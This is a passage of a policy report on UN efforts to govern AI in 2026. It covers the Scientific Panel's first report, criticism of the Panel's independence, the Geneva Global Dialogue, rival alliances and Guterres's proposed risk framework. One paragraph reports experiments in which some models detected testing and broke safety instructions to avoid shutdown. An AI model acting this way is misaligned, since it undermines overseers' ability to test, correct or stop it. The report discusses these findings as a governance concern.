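Governments would almost certainly have refused to create anything stronger. They spent about eight months negotiating two bodies without powers, and weakened a proposed declaration on AI governance in the process. The United States then voted against appointing the members of one of them, a panel that can only summarise research. An inspectorate would have met far more resistance, and not only from the United States. This explains why the bodies are weak, but they will be useful only if their reports change what governments and companies do.

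Chatham House thinks they could do this by creating new norms, which can be powerful even when they are not binding. The OECD's definition of an AI system, for example, had no legal force, but the EU adopted nearly the same wording in the AI Act, which is legally binding. A legislature with power over companies could likewise write a finding by the Scientific Panel into law.

The best test of the idea is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, which, like the AI panel, has no power to compel anyone. Its first report, in 1990, gave governments a common scientific basis for negotiating the UN climate convention, which they signed in 1992. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they asked the IPCC to study a warming limit of 1.5°C. Its 2018 report found that keeping to the limit with little or no overshoot would mean cutting net carbon dioxide emissions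 to zero by around 2050. The report helped to produce a binding law in Britain. The government asked its own climate advisers to reconsider the national target, and in 2019, about eight months after the report was published, Britain made net zero by 2050 a legal requirement.

Over the same period, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels kept growing, and they are now more than 60 percent higher than in 1990. They might have grown faster without the IPCC, but agreement on the science did not make governments act on the scale that the findings warranted. It also did not keep the United States in the Paris Agreement, which the country has left twice.

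The AI panel's advantage over the IPCC is speed. It must report every year, whereas an IPCC assessment cycle takes six or seven years, according to Oweke. The IPCC takes longer partly because governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. This process is increasingly political, but a government that has approved a finding cannot easily dismiss it later. Developing countries wanted some similar link between governments and the AI panel, but richer countries rejected it to protect the scientists' independence. As a result, governments cannot weaken the panel's report, but they also cannot be held to it.

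Even if the Panel is independent of governments, its findings may be cautious because its members have to agree with one another. Its other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, told the General Assembly in June 2026 that 40 scientists who must reach consensus "build toward the center". She asked governments to treat the result as the minimum level of the Panel's concern. Evidence is also harder to obtain than in climate science, where public agencies run many of the weather stations and satellites that collect the data. AI companies hold much of the information about their own models and, as Oweke notes, fund much of the research in the field.

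The AI panel differs most from the IPCC in what happens after a report. The IPCC had the most influence when its findings fed into treaty negotiations. The AI panel reports to a Dialogue that does not negotiate, and the UN is not holding treaty talks on civilian AI. For now, the panel's findings are most likely to matter in countries that are already writing AI laws and lack their own experts.

### Starting with allies instead

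The US government prefers to work with what Lovelace called "like-minded nations". The administration has not set out a detailed case for governing AI this way, but there is a good one. A handful of countries control the supply of advanced chips, so a few governments could achieve a great deal without waiting for all 193 UN members. Allies already share intelligence and could show one another test results they would never give a rival. They could also refuse to sell chips to countries that broke their rules. Haydn Belfield proposed using the same penalty to make states accept inspections. Even Thibault Camelli and Joris de Mooij, who want the UN to lead, accept that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards.

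Washington has built a group called Pax Silica. At its second summit, in June 2026, US under secretary of state Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He promoted partnerships among free-market economies as a route to growth. A group founded on that principle could enforce AI rules only if the United States, its leading member, changed its position.

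A stricter alliance would still leave out China. It could slow Chinese developers by withholding chips, but it could not inspect their laboratories, and countries that disliked the allies' terms could download Chinese models instead. China is also promoting its own grouping, WAICO. Oweke expects exclusive clubs to produce competing sets of rules, when more than 80 countries are already working on AI strategies or laws. Many developing countries would also distrust rules they had no part in writing. Oweke compares their push for a UN role on AI with their campaign for a UN tax convention, which they want because they consider the OECD's rules unfair.

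Universal membership would help most with countries that have few AI rules and no strong reason to prefer the American or the Chinese approach. They might accept a common safety test more readily from a body in which they have a vote than from the G7. Universal membership does much less to restrain the United States and China, the two leaders in AI. China has a seat in every UN discussion and supports the organisation's role, but that support commits it to little because the UN cannot inspect anyone.

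Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) proposes combining the two approaches by having smaller coalitions work within a UN framework. Some would pool computing power to depend less on the superpowers. Others would agree on standards for narrow problems, such as detecting deepfakes, and more countries could adopt those standards later. The proposal is realistic because it does not need American or Chinese consent, but without that consent it cannot bind either country. Both governments would have to agree to limits on the most advanced models. In September 2026, China was still open to international oversight within the UN and the United States was still opposed, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

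## 2026: The first report, the first Global Dialogue and Guterres's last proposals

The Scientific Panel's 40 members first met in March 2026, a month after their appointment. On 1 July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report, prepared in one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The members have yet to consult outside experts widely, and their first full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

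### What the Panel found

The members concluded that AI was improving faster than anyone could measure or govern it. They cited research showing that the length of the software tasks leading systems could complete had been doubling every four to seven months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score had risen from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) had reported a score of 74.2 percent for a model that could use tools. A yearly report on AI will often describe systems that newer ones have overtaken, so the shorter briefs the Panel can publish between reports may be more useful.

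Measurement is difficult partly because companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and in laboratory experiments some have broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. A model that passes a test might therefore behave differently in use. The Panel says this leaves governments with an "evidence dilemma", because they need evidence before making big decisions but it may arrive too late to help.

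The Panel's clearest figures show how concentrated AI development is. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China has 15 percent, and all other countries share the remaining 10 percent. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. Private companies built 91 percent of these models.

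The Panel argues that a country relying on foreign systems may gain useful tools but lose control over their safeguards and how well they suit local needs. Machine translation of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia with 7 to 9 million speakers, has confused the words for smallpox and syphilis. It has also turned a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides, and a developer that tested its model only in English would not notice such errors.

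The members found too little evidence to draw a conclusion on some questions. The Panel could not say how AI would affect labour markets overall. Employment had fallen by roughly 15 percent, in relative terms, among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs or wages. The Panel also could not say how much AI raises the risk that someone will deliberately start a pandemic. It counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI but found little evidence about how well any of them work, so governments can learn little from the report about which rules to copy.

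### Why the report makes no recommendations

The resolution that created the Panel requires its reports to be non-prescriptive. According to a Brookings Institution briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, also defended this as their own choice, arguing that recommendations would politicise the evidence. Their reasoning is sensible, because a government that dislikes a proposed policy has a motive to attack the science behind it, and the United States had voted against the Panel before it had written anything.

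In practice, the Scientific Panel sometimes went beyond description. It wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are a change that "demands action". It called a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists, and suggested that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres might help poorer countries. These remarks are mild, but the last two favour the UN, whose digital office runs the Panel's secretariat.

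### The dispute over independence

A week after the report was published, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the Panel had not shown it was independent and that readers had no way to check. They did not allege that anyone had captured the Panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the Advisory Body that proposed it.

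The report lists its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from technology wealth. It does not give the amounts or conditions of the funding, or include the members' declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, publishes its experts' disclosures in a searchable database. The critics also asked why the report gave so much attention to the most advanced models and to catastrophic risk, which are the research interests of some prominent members. They also questioned why it presented a "broad consensus" when the Panel's job includes documenting disagreement.

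They proposed that the Panel publish its method and records of its deliberations, and set out competing views with the strength of the evidence for each. They also wanted a standing committee that could exclude Panel members from topics where they had a conflict of interest, and a firewall between the Panel's scientific work and its secretariat, which sits within the UN's digital office. They asked governments and the UN to pool or ring-fence donations so that nobody could link one government's money to a particular piece of work.

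The Panel's account of its independence addresses some of these concerns. Its members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other outside source, and the staff who helped with drafting answered to the Panel on content. The Panel had full discretion over the text and the resolution gives states no right to approve it, though Tucker and colleagues were unsure whether governments could filter the findings. Their worry about money and conflicts of interest is harder to dismiss, because readers cannot tell from a promise to ignore instructions which members own shares in AI companies or receive research money from them.

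Tucker and colleagues also objected that the Panel criticised companies for testing themselves while itself relying on evidence from developers or groups close to them. This is less of a problem for the main numbers, because the research on software tasks comes from METR, which evaluates AI models but does not build them, and the shares of computing power come from a separate study of AI supercomputers. The objection matters more for claims about how safe a particular model is, because outsiders often have only the developer's own account.

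### The first Global Dialogue

Governments discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first full meeting of the Global Dialogue. According to the co-chairs' figures in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations and more than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and people from more than 1,000 organisations.

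Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This cannot be literally true, because UNESCO's member states, which include nearly every country, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. But the number is close to the 118 countries that the Advisory Body had found were in none of the seven initiatives it examined. Many of them now had somewhere to speak. Tanner and colleagues summarised a discussion in which several experts thought the Geneva meeting was the first real opportunity for poorer countries to influence global AI governance, while others found it too abstract.

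The organisers had spent six months consulting governments and others, and received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. A government with no large data centre in its country may reasonably worry more about access to AI than about a laboratory in California losing control of it. But in a brief on capacity-building published in November, the Panel pointed out that the two priorities overlap, because a country needs trained people and computing power to test whether a model works safely in its own languages.

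The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty. This was low-level representation, but the country had sent no one to the launch event. The European Union's representative, Roberto Viola, warned against a race to the bottom and stressed the need for independent science.

In his opening speech, Guterres asked for common safety baselines and common testing methods for the most advanced systems, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He also proposed a voluntary child safety pledge for AI companies. Signatories would test any system accessible to children for risks specific to children, under independent oversight. They would also prevent these systems from producing sexual images of children and ensure that they connect a child in distress with a person who can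 help.

The meeting's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary that identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI could do much for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine who benefits, so poorer countries need sustained investment and cooperation.
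- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to meet.

The summary contains no commitments, and most governments could accept all four points without changing a policy. None of the points mentions tests for advanced models, reports of serious incidents or the danger of losing control of AI agents, even though safety was one of the meeting's four themes and the Panel had just emphasised these problems. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* expressed doubt that dialogue alone could achieve much, because many of the problems have deeper geopolitical and economic causes.

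### Two rival groups

Other groups were also forming that summer. Pax Silica, the US-led partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, gained ten members in June and now has 24. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. A photograph in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) shows Guterres speaking at the opening of the Shanghai conference. Both groups are much smaller than the Dialogue, but the countries behind them have technology that others want. Many Pax Silica members hoped for guaranteed access to American models, after a US export-control order in June forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. China offered to help countries develop their own AI. The experts whose views Tanner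 and colleagues recorded were sceptical of both. Pax Silica had published no plan, while WAICO had no Western members, few African ones and no clear commitments.

### A fund for countries without computing power

The UN has no chips or advanced models to offer, so Guterres tried to raise money. In Geneva he returned to the idea of a global AI fund, which governments had declined to create in 2024, and promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for one that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. He said private companies had invested nearly half a trillion dollars in AI infrastructure in the previous year, and called public investment in poorer countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison. By then, more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a network to share training and expertise.

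The fund was still a proposal in November. If it relies on donations, it will compete for the same limited donations as the Panel, whose first report depended on three governments and one private fund. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a summit in Barbados that month made the more modest suggestion that governments, businesses and philanthropies could set up regional pools of AI chips. Neighbouring countries could then share computing power that none could afford alone.

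### Bridgetown and the proposed framework

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX asked in September for AI development to slow down, and executives at a meeting with Donald Trump agreed to a voluntary safety code, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres said that isolated voluntary pauses that are impossible to verify would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A company has little reason to stop if it cannot tell whether its rivals have stopped too.

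He made his own proposal on 23 November in Bridgetown, the capital of Barbados, at a summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados hosted together. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which reprints the UN's news service, lists six elements of the "AI Risk Management Framework" he wanted:

- safety measures that all countries have in common
- similar methods for testing AI systems
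- explicit standards and safeguards
- a minimum level of transparency
- evaluation and oversight of the most advanced models by independent parties
- help for every country in applying the framework

He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. The Advisory Body had suggested something similar in 2024, but governments left it out of the Global Digital Compact.

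Press accounts differed on how much he had asked of governments. The UN's news service quoted him calling on them to "begin discussions", while The Express Tribune quoted him asking them to develop the framework "within the next year". The quotations are from the same day and are compatible. He wanted talks to start promptly and produce a framework by about November 2027. That schedule is ambitious, given that governments took eleven months after the Compact to agree on the rules for two bodies that have no oversight powers.

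In 2023 Guterres had focused on an institution, naming the IAEA, the aviation agency ICAO and the climate panel as models. In 2026 he set out the work to be done and left open who would do it. The Scientific Panel already reviews research as the climate panel does. Common standards, with help for countries to apply them, would resemble ICAO's work. Independent evaluation of advanced models most resembles the IAEA's inspections, but the six elements do not include an organisation to carry it out, a duty on developers to open their models to evaluators, or a penalty for refusing.

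Judging whether a model is safe is also harder than measuring nuclear material, and the Panel had just warned that the methods for judging safety are immature. In that sense the framework is more demanding than the agency Guterres favoured in 2023, but provides less institutional capacity to carry it out.

Two other leaders at the summit proposed enforcement measures. French President Emmanuel Macron said companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted buyers to have a "kill switch" that would let a government cut off access to a model in an emergency. She also agreed that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in her country. Macron's approach could work for the EU, because companies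 do not want to lose access to its market. A developer could easily do without Barbados's business, so Barbados would probably need to negotiate jointly with many other small countries.

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that governments should use the Panel and the Dialogue to build cooperation, and work towards the framework with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He again compared AI with nuclear energy but, as in Geneva, only as one of several technologies, along with aviation and medicine, that people trust because governments hold their makers to account. The comparison supports making companies responsible for their products, which national laws can do without a new international agency.

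### Autonomous weapons

In 2023, Guterres asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and governments will miss that deadline. In his November speech, he was still urging them to start negotiating a legally binding agreement. He also warned against connecting AI to the systems that control nuclear weapons.

Three days earlier, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva had agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Guterres now has a drafting process, but the text may not be ready until late 2028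 and may not be a treaty. The Panel cannot contribute evidence on the subject because the resolution excludes military AI from its work.

### What happens in 2027

The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs are ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. The Panel will present its first full report there. It may publish further briefs before then, and its planned topics include child safety, the environment and whether existing ways of governing AI work.

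Williams and Cha must also lead the consultations on "common understandings" that the resolution requires. These consultations are the most obvious route for Guterres's framework, because governments have already agreed to hold them. Governments could use them to settle on a shared method for testing models or a common form for reporting incidents. A majority of the General Assembly could later endorse the agreed text in a non-binding resolution, even without American support.

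Tanner and colleagues expected the review of the Global Digital Compact to coincide with the May meeting, but the resolution places it in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The timing matters because the Dialogue has no meeting scheduled after New York. If governments want a third one, they will have to agree to it in the review or pass a separate resolution.

Guterres will have left by then. On 24 November, less than six weeks before the end of his term, governments had not yet chosen his successor. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a candidate. Guterres said he would advise his successor that humanity must control AI properly to "maintain control of our world".
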